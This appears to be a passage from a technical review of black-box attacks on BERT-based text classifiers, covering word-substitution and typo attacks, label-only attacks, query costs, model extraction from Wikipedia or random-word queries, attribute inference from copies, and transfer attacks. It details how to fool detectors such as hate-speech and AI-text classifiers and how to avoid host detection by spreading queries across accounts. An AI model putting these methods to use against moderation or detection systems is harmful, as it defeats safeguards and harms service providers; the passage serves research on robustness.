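Most of the drop in accuracy depends on the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on MR fell to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

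The same program also attacked a convolutional network and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. It needed no adjustment for either, because it doesn't use any information about the architecture. On MR, BERT was somewhat harder to fool and took more queries than the convolutional network, which ended at 2.8% accuracy after 123 queries per text.

In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) had used a similar ranking with misspellings instead of synonyms. Their attack, DeepWordBug, swaps two neighbouring letters, or replaces, deletes or inserts one, so that "Team" becomes "Taem" or "Texm". Their word-based victim had a fixed dictionary and turned every word outside it into the same "unknown" vector, so a single wrong letter could remove a word's meaning from the input. DeepWordBug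 queries the victim only for the ranking, not between edits, and the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Making 30 edits per text reduced an LSTM's accuracy by an average of 68% (relative) across eight datasets. On spam emails, which average 190 words, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 25.8%. An AG News story in this data has only about 41 words, so 30 edits would put a typo in roughly three quarters of the words.

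Gao and colleagues also tested an attacker who ranked words using the LSTM's gradients (how the output changes with each input). This reduced accuracy by only 16% on average, so full knowledge of the model helped this attack less than querying it once per word.

They did not test BERT, which splits an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces and so probably loses less when a letter is wrong. The nearest recent evidence comes from a detector of AI-written text that uses ModernBERT, a newer encoder. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) reports that the detector scored 0.998 under simple character edits and 0.962 under synonym replacement, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. After paraphrasing, it caught only about half of the AI-written texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The developers had trained this detector on altered texts, so an ordinary one might do worse.

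### Attacks that see only the label

*TextDecepter* (2020), an early label-only attack, notes that a provider can easily hide the probabilities. Removing one word then reveals little, because the label usually stays the same. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) solved this by starting with a text that already fools the victim and working backwards.

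The attack first replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label flips, giving up once it has replaced 30% of the words. It then puts original words back, one at a time, as long as the label stays wrong. Finally, a genetic algorithm keeps a population of up to 30 altered texts, combines and varies them for up to 100 rounds, and favours those closest in meaning to the original. The attacker measures similarity locally and queries the victim only to check that each candidate still gets the wrong label.

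Maheshwary and colleagues' attack did better than TextFooler with less information. It reduced BERT's accuracy to 7.4% on MR and 1.1% on IMDB, compared with 11.5% and 13.6% for TextFooler, and changed about half as many words on IMDB. They compared accuracy, words changed and grammatical errors, but not the number of queries. Each variation can require trying up to 50 synonyms on the victim, so the attack can take thousands of queries.

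Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, filled this gap by giving each attack on a BERT victim a fixed number of queries per text. Their own label-only attack, also called LBA, starts from the same kind of random flip. It then proposes one synonym swap at a time, scores the new text locally, and usually sends it to the victim only if it looks promising. The score is based on fluency, similarity to the original, and how often changes at that position have appeared in earlier successes. All the label-only attacks in the comparison share the random start and therefore have the same success rate, so they differ only in the quality of the final text.

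| Dataset | Queries allowed | TextFooler's success | Label-only success | Words changed, Maheshwary and colleagues | Words changed, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 14% | 91% | 31% | 14% |
| MR | 150 | 73% | 95% | 24% | 12% |
| AG News | 100 | 16% | 78% | 39% | 14% |
| AG News | 300 | 56% | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Yelp | 200 | 32% | 97% | 34% | 8% |
| Yelp | 600 | 80% | 99.6% | 20% | 7% |
| IMDB | 400 | 40% | 87% | 23% | 4% |
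| IMDB | 1,000 | 75% | 93% | 19% | 4% |

TextFooler does badly on small budgets because it uses most of its queries to rank words. For a 152-word Yelp review, ranking takes 152 of 200 queries before the first substitution. A random start flips the label quickly but leaves a mangled text, and further queries mainly repair it. Hiding the scores therefore does little to stop an attacker from getting a wrong label. It mostly lowers the quality of the attacker's text, and LBA has made even that loss fairly small.

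### What the attacker pays

An attacker without knowledge of the model has to query it instead, and needs new queries for every text. At Google's price of $1 per thousand queries, TextFooler costs about 17 cents for an MR sentence, $1.13 for an IMDB review and $4.40 for a long news article. That is cheap for one text, but attacking a thousand Yelp reviews would take 827,000 queries and cost $827. Solving for the head of a frozen BERT-base took 769 queries in all, fewer than TextFooler needs for a single Yelp review.

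The host also sees every query. An attacker sends hundreds of near-identical versions of one text, often within minutes, which no ordinary customer would do. *TextHacker* (2022) notes that a host can deny access when it detects too many requests in a short time, and Guo and colleagues cite the risk of exposure as one reason to keep query budgets low. An attacker could spread the queries over several accounts, or search for errors on a surrogate model, whose queries the host cannot see.

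### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

A change in the classifier's label counts as an error only if the correct label has stayed the same. Jin and colleagues asked two judges per task to label the texts, and the judges gave the original and altered versions the same label in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. However, the judges saw only 100 examples per dataset, and the MR examples came from an attack on the LSTM.

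Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". One of them turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its verdict from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake. In half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original, and people could tell real from altered MR sentences 69% of the time.

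The team then tightened TextFooler's checks. They added the grammar checker and set the similarity thresholds at the level where surveyed readers agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. These changes sharply reduced the attack's success rate on BERT.

| Dataset | Original checks | Stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
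| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word-similarity threshold accounted for most of the drop in attack success. Removing it while keeping the other checks raised the success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%. Some errors are real even under the stricter checks. In one case, BERT's classification of a review telling readers to skip a film changed when "film" was replaced with "films".

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, came to a harsher conclusion. They had crowdworkers rate 100 single word swaps from each of four attacks, shown in a few words of context. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above "somewhat agree" that the meaning had survived, and its rivals did worse. If $q$ is the share of acceptable swaps and $p(i)$ the share of attacks that change $i$ words, the share of attacks in which every swap is acceptable is roughly

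$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i.$$

With $q = 0.24$, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of passing, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance. Hauser and colleagues estimate that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks fail this test. They also found that applying TextFooler's modest minimum for word similarity to another attack, BERT-Attack, cut its success rate on AG News from 79% to 21%.

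The formula treats swaps as independent and fails a text for a single bad swap, which is too strict for many purposes. A spammer, for example, only needs the overall message to survive. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, came closer to measuring this by asking 378 people for the sentiment of short reviews altered by nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Participants mislabelled 28% of the altered texts, but also 11% of the untouched reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 points. Results varied by attack: people labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, not significantly below the 88.8% for originals, but only 55.4% of those from two attacks that use a language model to choose the replacement words.

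TextFooler's texts thus often lose shades of meaning but keep their positive or negative sentiment. They also look odd. Participants thought a computer had altered 61.5% of them, compared with 21.4% of the originals. This matters if a person reads the text, as with a phishing email, but hardly at all if only a program does. The study covered sentiment in texts of up to 50 words, so topic or fraud labels might survive less well.

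Word swapping itself causes some of the clumsiness. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who substituted words by hand also introduced grammatical errors into 34.7% of the reviews.

Query limits make attacks more likely to change a text's true label. Maheshwary and colleagues reported that evaluators gave 96% of their altered IMDB reviews the original label. When Guo and colleagues limited the same attack to 700 queries per review, ten volunteers labelled only 64.4% correctly. The volunteers labelled 90.6% of LBA's altered IMDB reviews correctly, but only 70.4% of its altered MR sentences, which are shorter. They judged just 50 texts per attack and dataset, but a success rate of over 90% within 50 queries on MR clearly overstates the number of real errors.

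### Newer attacks and newer classifiers

Recent work mostly tries to reduce the number of queries. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, speed up the ranking by first removing whole sentences to find the one that matters most, then searching it word by word. For a review of ten sentences with 20 words each, this finds the first word to change in about 30 queries instead of 200.

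On IMDB reviews and DistilBERT, the method cut the mean number of queries from 425, with the usual word-by-word ranking, to 362, a saving of 15%, while success held steady at about 98%. The team reports a saving of up to 25.82%, but its example, a drop from 484 queries to 362, is a comparison with an earlier method based on binary search. On the language model Llama 3, the method saved no queries, though attacks still succeeded 97% of the time. The most resistant victim was DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, with a success rate of about 71% on IMDB, though on Yelp the attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time. These attacks could change any number of words, so their success rates are best compared with TextFooler's original rates, not those measured under stricter rules.

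Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, observe that different label-only attacks succeed on different texts. They search for the best sequence of three attacks out of seven, using 100 film reviews and their own BERT model, then run that sequence on other victims with a shared query budget. The sequence beat the single attacks on victims including DistilBERT and the language model Qwen2.5. An attacker can therefore tune the sequence offline, without sending the victim any queries.

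Language models used as classifiers are harder to fool, but attacks still often succeed. Guo and colleagues flipped 90% of Llama 2's correct answers and 72% of GPT-4o's with 50 queries per MR sentence, and 63% and 51% with 200 queries per Yelp review. LBA had to change about a fifth of the words to fool GPT-4o, so some of these flips probably happened because the edits changed the text's meaning. All of these models are at least a year old, and there seems to be no published test of this kind on the strongest models of 2026.

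Some classifiers read text that has to function, such as web requests. *WADBERT* (2026) describes a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests that kept between 63% and 84% accuracy under attacks that included TextFooler. The altered requests scored high on sentence similarity, but that does not guarantee that they are still valid or harmful. Unlike a film review, which only becomes slightly odd when a word is replaced, a web attack may become a request that the server rejects.

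## Controlled experiments: copying a BERT classifier from its answers

An attacker who trains a copy of the victim needs only one set of queries, while an attacker who searches for errors on the victim itself must keep querying it. The usual way to make a copy is to fine-tune a public model on the victim's answers. This also works on fine-tuned victims because it does not require their exact embeddings. The attacker needs texts to send to the victim, and Krishna and colleagues tested how well the method works when those texts are unsuitable.

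### Queries made from Wikipedia

Krishna's team created the victim models by fine-tuning BERT-large, the 24-layer version of BERT, on four tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and in MNLI, the relation between two sentences. In SQuAD, it marks the words in a paragraph that answer a question, and in BoolQ, it answers a yes-or-no question about a paragraph. The attacker starts from the same public BERT-large.

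The team built two kinds of queries from WikiText-103, a public collection of Wikipedia text. Each random-word query for SST-2 was as long as a sentence picked from the collection, with words drawn at random from the 10,000 most common. The victim rated one of them, "identifying Prior destroyers Ontario retaining singles", 80% negative. The Wikipedia queries were real sentences in which the team replaced every word outside those 10,000 with a random common one, so many of them also read oddly.

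For tasks with two inputs, the attacker builds the second input from the first. For MNLI, the attacker copies the first sentence and replaces three of its words at random. For SQuAD and BoolQ, the attacker forms a question by drawing words from the paragraph and putting a typical opening word in front, such as "what" or "is". SQuAD questions also get a question mark.

These rules matter because the copy must be trained on every kind of answer. When the MNLI queries paired two unrelated Wikipedia sentences, the victim almost always answered "neutral" or "contradiction", and the copy reached only 52% accuracy. When the second sentence was a reshuffled version of the first, the victim mostly answered "entailment" (the first sentence implies the second), and the copy reached 56%. When the second sentence was the first with three words replaced, the victim gave all three answers, and accuracy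 rose to 76%, or 78% with common words only. On SQuAD, adding the opening word and question mark raised the score of the copy trained on random words from 71.0 to 79.1.

### How close the copies came

The table shows results when the attacker sends as many queries as the victim had training examples, plus one larger run for BoolQ. SQuAD scores are F1, which gives partial credit when predicted words overlap with the correct ones.

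| Task | Queries | Cost | Victim's score | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia | Agreement, random words | Agreement, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 92.8% | 94.9% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% | – | 72.5% |
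| BoolQ, 50 times the data | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% | – | 84.7% |

On SST-2 the copies nearly matched the victim, but on MNLI they scored eight to ten points lower. On BoolQ, the victim is not much better than always giving the more common answer, which scores 62.1%, so a copy can learn little from its answers.

On SST-2, the Wikipedia copy also repeats most of the victim's mistakes. The two models disagree on 5.1 of every 100 sentences, and because there are only two classes, exactly one of them is wrong each time. The copy makes 1.7 more errors per 100 sentences than the victim, so it errs alone on 3.4 and the victim errs alone on 1.7. The copy therefore repeats 5.2 of the victim's 6.9 errors.

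Some of that overlap would occur without any copying, because a sentence that is hard for one BERT is often hard for another. As a baseline on SQuAD, Krishna and colleagues trained five victims on the same data with different random seeds, and their answers to held-out questions agreed with one another at 90.4 F1. The Wikipedia copy agreed with its victim at 86.6 F1, within four points of the agreement between models trained on the real data.

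Google didn't sell a service for MNLI, SQuAD or BoolQ, so the team estimated those costs from the prices of Google's other text services. Krishna and Papernot point out in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?* that an attacker might pay less, because several services give each IP address some free queries, which could be collected from many addresses.

Extra queries brought diminishing returns. The next table gives the copies' scores by query budget, as a multiple of the victim's training set.

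| Task and queries | 0.1x | 0.5x | 1x | 5x | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, random words | 75.9 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| SST-2, Wikipedia | 89.6 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| MNLI, random words | 59.1 | 75.7 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.6 |
| MNLI, Wikipedia | 68.0 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 79.7 | 79.3 |
| SQuAD, random words | 60.6 | 75.8 | 79.1 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| SQuAD, Wikipedia | 72.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.4 |
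| BoolQ, Wikipedia | 62.1 | 64.7 | 66.8 | 69.8 | 70.3 |

An SST-2 copy trained on the victim's answers to about 6,700 Wikipedia sentences, which cost roughly $6, reached 89.6% accuracy. A BERT-large trained on a tenth of the real SST-2 data scored 90.4%, so a Wikipedia sentence labeled by the victim was almost as useful for training as a real example labeled by a human. This was not true of MNLI, where a model trained on a tenth of the real pairs scored 81.9%, better than any copy, even one trained on 3.9 million answers. A copy apparently can't learn everything the victim does with real pairs from made-up ones.

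Hiding the probabilities made almost no difference. When the attacker saw only the top label, the accuracy of the Wikipedia copies fell from 91.4% to 91.3% on SST-2, from 77.8% to 77.1% on MNLI and from 66.8% to 66.0% on BoolQ. In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, Chen, He and colleagues (2021) found somewhat larger losses of 0.7 to 2.8 points on three other tasks with BERT-base. Returning only labels stops the attacker from solving for the head directly but does little to prevent copying. Krishna's team also tested two defences, and an attacker who expected them could get around both.

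### Why nonsense works

Surprisingly, a model can learn to classify film reviews from a victim's answers to strings of random words. With a frozen encoder, this works because any text with a known embedding gives an equation in the classifier's weights, whether or not the text means anything. For fine-tuned victims, the best evidence of why it works comes from the five SQuAD models.

On their own training questions, the five models agreed at 96.9 F1. Their agreement fell to 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words, so for much of the nonsense the answer depends on the random seed. Krishna and colleagues ranked the queries by how well the five models agreed and trained copies on the top and bottom of the ranking. Copies trained on high-agreement queries consistently beat copies trained on the same number of random or low-agreement ones, and the gap was widest when there were few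 queries. Krishna and Papernot suggest that high-agreement queries are the closest to real data. They add that attackers could not select queries this way in practice, because they would need several versions of the victim and a large pool of queries that it had already answered.

The team also tested whether the high-agreement queries made sense to people. Three graduate students answered 20 Wikipedia questions and 20 random-word questions on which all five models had given the same answer. The students matched the models' answer exactly 23% of the time on the Wikipedia questions and 22% on the random-word questions, compared with 77% on real SQuAD questions. All three students gave the same answer to only four of the Wikipedia questions and two of the random-word questions. In interviews, they said they looked for names in the passage near words that also appeared in the question.

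That strategy leaves most of the models' behavior unexplained. Nonsense queries may also reveal patterns in the victim's answers, such as which words push a review towards "positive", how long an answer tends to be, or how much shared wording counts as entailment. The surrogate already has a good model of English from pretraining, so it would only have to learn these patterns. This would explain why a surrogate without pretraining does much worse on the same queries.

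### Copying with a few hundred queries

Krishna's smallest SST-2 budget was thousands of queries. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, tried 120 to 960, using only hard labels and BERT-base for both the victim and the copy. They report that random words did not work well at this scale, and random Wikipedia sentences often failed too. A hate speech detector could give random sentences one label thirty times as often as the other. With 191 such queries, each of ten copies agreed with the victim on 45.2% of texts, probably because each copy gave every text the same label.

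Their remedy uses a public model trained on MNLI. For a film-review classifier, the attacker runs every sentence in the Wikipedia collection through this model locally and keeps those with at least a 95% predicted probability of implying "This is a movie review." The attacker then groups these sentences into one cluster for each query in the budget and sends the victim the sentence nearest the centre of each cluster. The table gives the average agreement over ten runs.

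| Victim's task | Queries | Random Wikipedia sentences | Selected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 75.8% |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7% | 81.0% |
| SST-2 | 201 | 67.8% | 82.5% |
| SST-2 | 536 | 78.6% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 120 | 53.4% | 65.3% |
| IMDB | 320 | 63.2% | 79.9% |
| AG News | 360 | 75.9% | 81.9% |
| AG News | 960 | 82.3% | 85.3% |

Selection helped least on AG News, presumably because much of Wikipedia already reads like news. With 120 random reviews from the IMDB victim's own training set, the copy agreed with the victim 75.5% of the time on average, ten points more than with 120 selected Wikipedia sentences.

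Chen, He and colleagues saw the same dependence on subject matter at larger budgets. The victim that was hardest to copy sorted blog posts into ten topics with 97.1% accuracy. When the number of queries was a tenth the size of the victim's training set, a copy trained on news articles reached only 18.0% accuracy, and one trained on product reviews reached 36.8%. With five times as many queries as training examples, the figures rose to 87.6% and 92.8%. A copy trained on unlabelled blog posts from the victim's own source reached 95.6% with only as many queries as training examples. On a task of predicting five-star ratings from Trustpilot reviews, a copy trained on queries from the same source was more accurate than its victim (86.5% against 85.5%). The researchers suggest that soft labels regularize the copy by discouraging it from fitting noise.

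### When the surrogate has a different architecture

Krishna and colleagues then tested attackers who do not know the victim's model. They first tried every combination of the two sizes of BERT as victim and copy, using Wikipedia queries.

| Victim | Surrogate | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% | 83.0 |
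| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% | 81.2 |

BERT-large was the better surrogate for both BERT-base and BERT-large victims. Matching the victim's size still helped somewhat. A BERT-base surrogate scored 3.2 points higher on MNLI and 1.8 points higher on SQuAD when it copied a BERT-base victim than when it copied BERT-large, even though BERT-large is the stronger model.

They next tried two surrogates outside the BERT family against a BERT-large victim on SQuAD. XLNet-large is a pretrained model that outperformed BERT on many tasks at the time. QANet is a small network with 1.3 million parameters that starts from random weights. They trained QANet with and without GloVe, a public set of word vectors.

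| Surrogate | Real questions, correct answers | Wikipedia queries, victim's answers | Random words, victim's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 90.6 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| XLNet-large | 92.8 | 89.2 | 80.9 |
| QANet with GloVe | 79.6 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| QANet without GloVe | 70.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

XLNet copied BERT better than another BERT model did. QANet lost 20.7 points on the nonsense Wikipedia queries, while BERT-large lost 4.5. QANet with GloVe scored 79.5 when it learned from the victim's answers to real questions, so its loss came from the nonsense text rather than the answers. This fits the idea that pretraining gives a model knowledge of language that it can't get from such queries.

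The team concluded that attackers should fine-tune the strongest model available and that "matching architectures is a secondary concern". This conclusion rests on accuracy, since none of the mismatch experiments measured agreement with the victim. XLNet also beat BERT-large by 2.2 points on the real data, so much of its 3.1-point lead as a copy probably comes from being a better model. It may have corrected some of the victim's mistakes, which would raise its accuracy and lower its agreement. The result therefore matters most to an attacker who wants a working product, since these experiments do not show whether XLNet repeats the victim's errors.

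Chen, He and colleagues instead varied the victim, training BERT-base to copy BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each in two sizes, on the Trustpilot task. All six copies scored between 85.2% and 86.1%, but these scores too measure only accuracy.

Dai and colleagues measured agreement on hate speech for every pairing of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet as victim and surrogate, using about 950 queries. Copies trained on random Wikipedia sentences did well only when the architectures matched, while copies trained on selected sentences did well in every pairing. The researchers also copied a hate speech detector that consisted of ChatGPT instructed to label sentences. With about 1,500 queries, RoBERTa-large agreed with it on 85.4% of texts, and GPT-2 Medium, which is similar in size but closer to ChatGPT in design, agreed on 75.3%. Both figures are the best of ten runs, so a typical attempt would do worse. The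 results suggest that a surrogate's suitability for classification can matter more than its resemblance to the victim, and that a mismatch does the most harm when the queries are few and badly chosen.

### Where high agreement breaks down

Agreement is usually measured on ordinary test texts. On new Wikipedia queries built exactly like its training queries, the SQuAD copy agreed with its victim at only 59.2 F1, against 86.6 on real questions. The random-word copy reached 50.5 on new random-word queries. Krishna and colleagues rightly take this as a sign of poor functional equivalence, but the five victims trained on the real data agreed with one another even less, at 53.0 on the Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on the random-word queries. Two models trained for the same task can behave quite differently on strange input, and copying seems to reduce the difference without removing it.

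Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, looked for a similar gap on ordinary inputs. They used two standard extraction methods to copy a BERT classifier of sentiment in financial texts into another BERT. The copies agreed with the victim on 92% to 94% of test texts. They then made 500 variants of each copy by randomly switching off a small share of its connections, and kept only the variants that performed about as well. With 1% to 3% of connections switched off, at least one variant contradicted the copy's label on 14% to 32% of the test texts.

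That measure is strict, because a single variant out of 500 giving a different answer is enough to count as disagreement. If two copies each agree with a two-class victim on 93% of texts, they can disagree with each other on at most 14%. The variants all come from a single copy, so the experiment does not show how much the results of two separate attacks would differ. The safer conclusion is that an attacker whose copy agrees with the victim on 93% of texts cannot know which individual answers match. Baltz and colleagues used BERT for both the victim and the copy, and they expect a wider spread when the architectures differ.

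Other recent copies of text classifiers agree with the originals at similar rates. Shen and colleagues, in *HateBench* (2025), trained BERT surrogates on the answers of three hate speech detectors. The surrogate for Google's Perspective agreed with it on 95.0% of texts, and those for OpenAI's Moderation service and the open detector TweetHate each agreed with the original on 93.3%. On AI-written texts, a RoBERTa copy of Perspective was 84.1% accurate, compared with 82.1% for Perspective itself. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, reran the study and broadly confirmed its results.

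Most other extraction research has moved on to models that generate text. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks on these models. Nobody seems to have repeated the random-word attack, or Krishna's comparison of architectures, on newer encoders such as ModernBERT.

### Inferring facts about authors from the copy

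A copy can also be a tool for learning about people. Chen, He and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use one to infer the gender and age of people whose texts had trained the victim, or which well-known people a news story mentioned. They published a revised version as He, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!*

The attacker first copies the victim, BERT-base in the main tests, into another BERT-base. The attacker also needs similar texts whose writers' gender and age they know. They embed these texts with the copy and train a small two-layer network to predict the attribute from the embedding. They then embed a text from the victim's training data with the copy and apply the small network, so they must already have everything in that text except the sensitive attribute.

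The team used three datasets: Trustpilot reviews, blog posts and news stories. The first two are labeled with the author's gender and age, and the team reduced age to two groups. For the news stories, the attacker had to identify which of five frequently named people appeared. The team reported "empirical privacy", which is 100 minus the attacker's score, and the table converts it back to the attacker's score. That score is the average of gender and age accuracy for the first two datasets and F1 for the third. The attacker queried the victim with product reviews for the first two datasets and news articles for the third, using as many queries as the victim had training examples.

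| Dataset and attribute | Always guessing the more common value | Public BERT, not fine-tuned | Copy of the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, names | 50.1 | 30.6 | 84.2 |
| Blog posts, gender and age | 50.4% | 56.0% | 65.7% |
| Trustpilot, gender and age | 61.9% | 50.6% | 64.0% |

Both versions describe the attack as 3.57 to 4.97 times as effective as the baselines on news. Those ratios compare how often the attacker fails. The failure score was 49.9 or 69.4 for the baselines and 14.0 for the attack at its best setting. The gain on names is large by any measure. On blog posts it is moderate, and on Trustpilot the attacker does barely better than always guessing the more common gender and age group.

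It is less clear that the victim leaked anything about its training data. The public BERT did worse than always guessing the same label on two of the three datasets, which suggests that the small network, trained for three epochs at a very low learning rate, learned little from those embeddings. This makes it a weak baseline. A BERT fine-tuned on public reviews and labels unrelated to the victim would be a fairer one, but the team did not try this. They also did not check whether the attack works better on the victim's training texts than on other texts of the same kind. If it works equally well on both, the copy is a tool for profiling authors, which is a different privacy problem from leaking training data.

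The form of the victim's answers affected the result. Using hard labels lowered the score on names from 84.2 to 77.5, while flattening the probabilities so that the top label stood out less raised it to 88.7. The answers evidently shape what the copy's embeddings retain, but this does not show that the answers carry facts about particular people.

Architecture affected this attack more than it affected the copy's accuracy. On Trustpilot, the attacker scored 64.0% when both models were BERT-base and 61.9% to 63.4% with the five other victims. The lowest score came from an XLNet-base victim, whose copy was the most accurate of the six, and it equals the score for always guessing the same answer. The team still calls the leak severe when the architectures differ, but the Trustpilot figures do not support this, and the team published no such results for names, where the attack was strongest.

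## Controlled experiments: attacking a victim through its copy

Attackers can search their own copy of a classifier for errors as long as they like, because nobody counts or bills their queries to it. In a June 2021 conference paper, He et al. presented the main test of whether those errors carry over to the original. They built four victim classifiers from BERT, trained a copy of each on its answers, altered texts to fool the copy, and sent those texts to the victim. Under the best conditions for the attacker, about three in four of the altered texts fooled the victim. When the victim and the copy were built on different models, the figure dropped as low as 28%.

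### Copying the four victims

One victim predicts the star rating of Trustpilot reviews, and another classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative. A third sorts AG News stories into four topics, and the fourth sorts blog posts into ten. Each copy starts from the same public BERT model as its victim and trains for four passes over the victim's outputs, which include a probability for every category.

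He and colleagues queried each victim with its own training texts without their labels, with Amazon product reviews, and with articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The reviews are close in subject to the Yelp victim's training texts and far from the AG News victim's, while the reverse is true of the news articles. The table shows each copy's accuracy, where 1x means as many queries as the victim had training texts.

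| Victim's task | Queries at 1x | Google price at 1x | Victim | Copy, victim's own texts | Copy, reviews, 1x | Copy, reviews, 5x | Copy, news, 1x | Copy, news, 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 22,142 | $22.10 | 85.5% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 85.8% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Yelp | 520,000 | $520 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 94.1% | 95.0% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| AG News | 112,000 | $112 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 88.6% | 91.3% | 90.5% | 92.3% |
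| Blog posts | 7,098 | $7.10 | 97.1% | 96.8% | 88.2% | 92.8% | 83.1% | 87.6% |

He et al. found that copies trained on other people's texts reached 0.85 to 0.99 times the victim's accuracy, except for the Trustpilot copy trained on 5x reviews, which was slightly more accurate than its victim. Queries on the victim's subject worked better, though extra queries could sometimes make up for a mismatch. On AG News, training on five times as many reviews gave a more accurate copy than training on the smaller set of news articles, but on Yelp, five times as many news articles still gave a copy one point less accurate than the smaller set of reviews did.

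The lowest attack cost the team quotes, $7.10, buys a blog copy that scores nine points below its victim if the queries are reviews and 14 points below if they are news articles. That budget is also close to the minimum for the blog task. With half as many queries, the blog copy reached 84.6% using reviews but only 32.9% using news articles. The AG News copy was much less sensitive to the number of queries, scoring 89.1% after just 11,200 news articles, which would cost about $11.

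### Choosing typos on the copy

For the second stage, He and colleagues borrowed a method from *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020), which studied how badly ordinary typing mistakes hurt BERT. The method needs the model's gradients, which an attacker has for a copy but not for a hosted victim.

The program first splits the text into BERT's word pieces and computes how much a small change in each piece's vector would change the model's error. It takes the piece with the largest effect and misspells the whole word that contains it in several ways. It may insert or delete a character, swap two neighbouring ones, replace a character with one from a nearby key ("oh" becomes "0h"), spell the word by sound ("egg" becomes "agg") or use a common misspelling from a list on Wikipedia. The program then runs the model on each version and stops if one of them changes the label. Otherwise it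 keeps one of the misspellings and repeats the process, up to a fixed number of typos.

In Sun's tests on film-review sentences, a single typo in the word with the largest gradient lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, while a typo in a random word lowered it only to 86.1%. After ten typos, however, accuracy was 53.0% with gradient-chosen words and 39.3% with random ones, because the gradient method kept selecting words that already had typos. Much of the damage comes from the way BERT splits words. It breaks "inspird", a misspelling of "inspire", into "ins", "pi" and "rd", which share nothing useful with the original. People noticed the gradient-chosen typos less often than random ones. Ten volunteers had three seconds to read each of 100 sentences, with up to five typos per sentence. On average, they spotted a mistake in 18.8 sentences when the words were chosen by gradient and 45.6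 when they were chosen at random.

He and colleagues ran this search on their copies and measured how often the resulting texts fooled the victims. They did the same with three attacks that use only a model's outputs: DeepWordBug (which also makes typos), TextFooler (which substitutes synonyms) and TextBugger (which does both). In each cell, the first figure is for a copy made with 1x queries and the second for a copy made with 5x. The queries were news articles for AG News and reviews for the other three tasks.

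| Victim's task | Categories | Typos chosen by gradient | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 5 | 48.6% / 47.3% | 18.4% / 18.2% | 21.3% / 21.1% | 27.5% / 27.1% |
| Yelp | 2 | 35.5% / 43.3% | 18.5% / 25.7% | 16.3% / 21.3% | 17.3% / 21.9% |
| AG News | 4 | 47.5% / 53.6% | 25.6% / 35.3% | 16.1% / 24.7% | 18.5% / 24.9% |
| Blog posts | 10 | 64.9% / 76.5% | 52.9% / 67.8% | 41.2% / 62.7% | 34.7% / 64.4% |

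More queries raised transfer on every task except Trustpilot, where the smaller copy was already about as accurate as the victim. He and colleagues attribute the gains to a more faithful copy. That is plausible, but they measured the copies' accuracy, not their agreement with the victims. The blog victim was the easiest to fool even though its copy was the least accurate relative to the original, so some of the variation must come from the task. With ten categories, a text can be misclassified in more ways, and at 1x the transfer rates increase with the number of categories, though four tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

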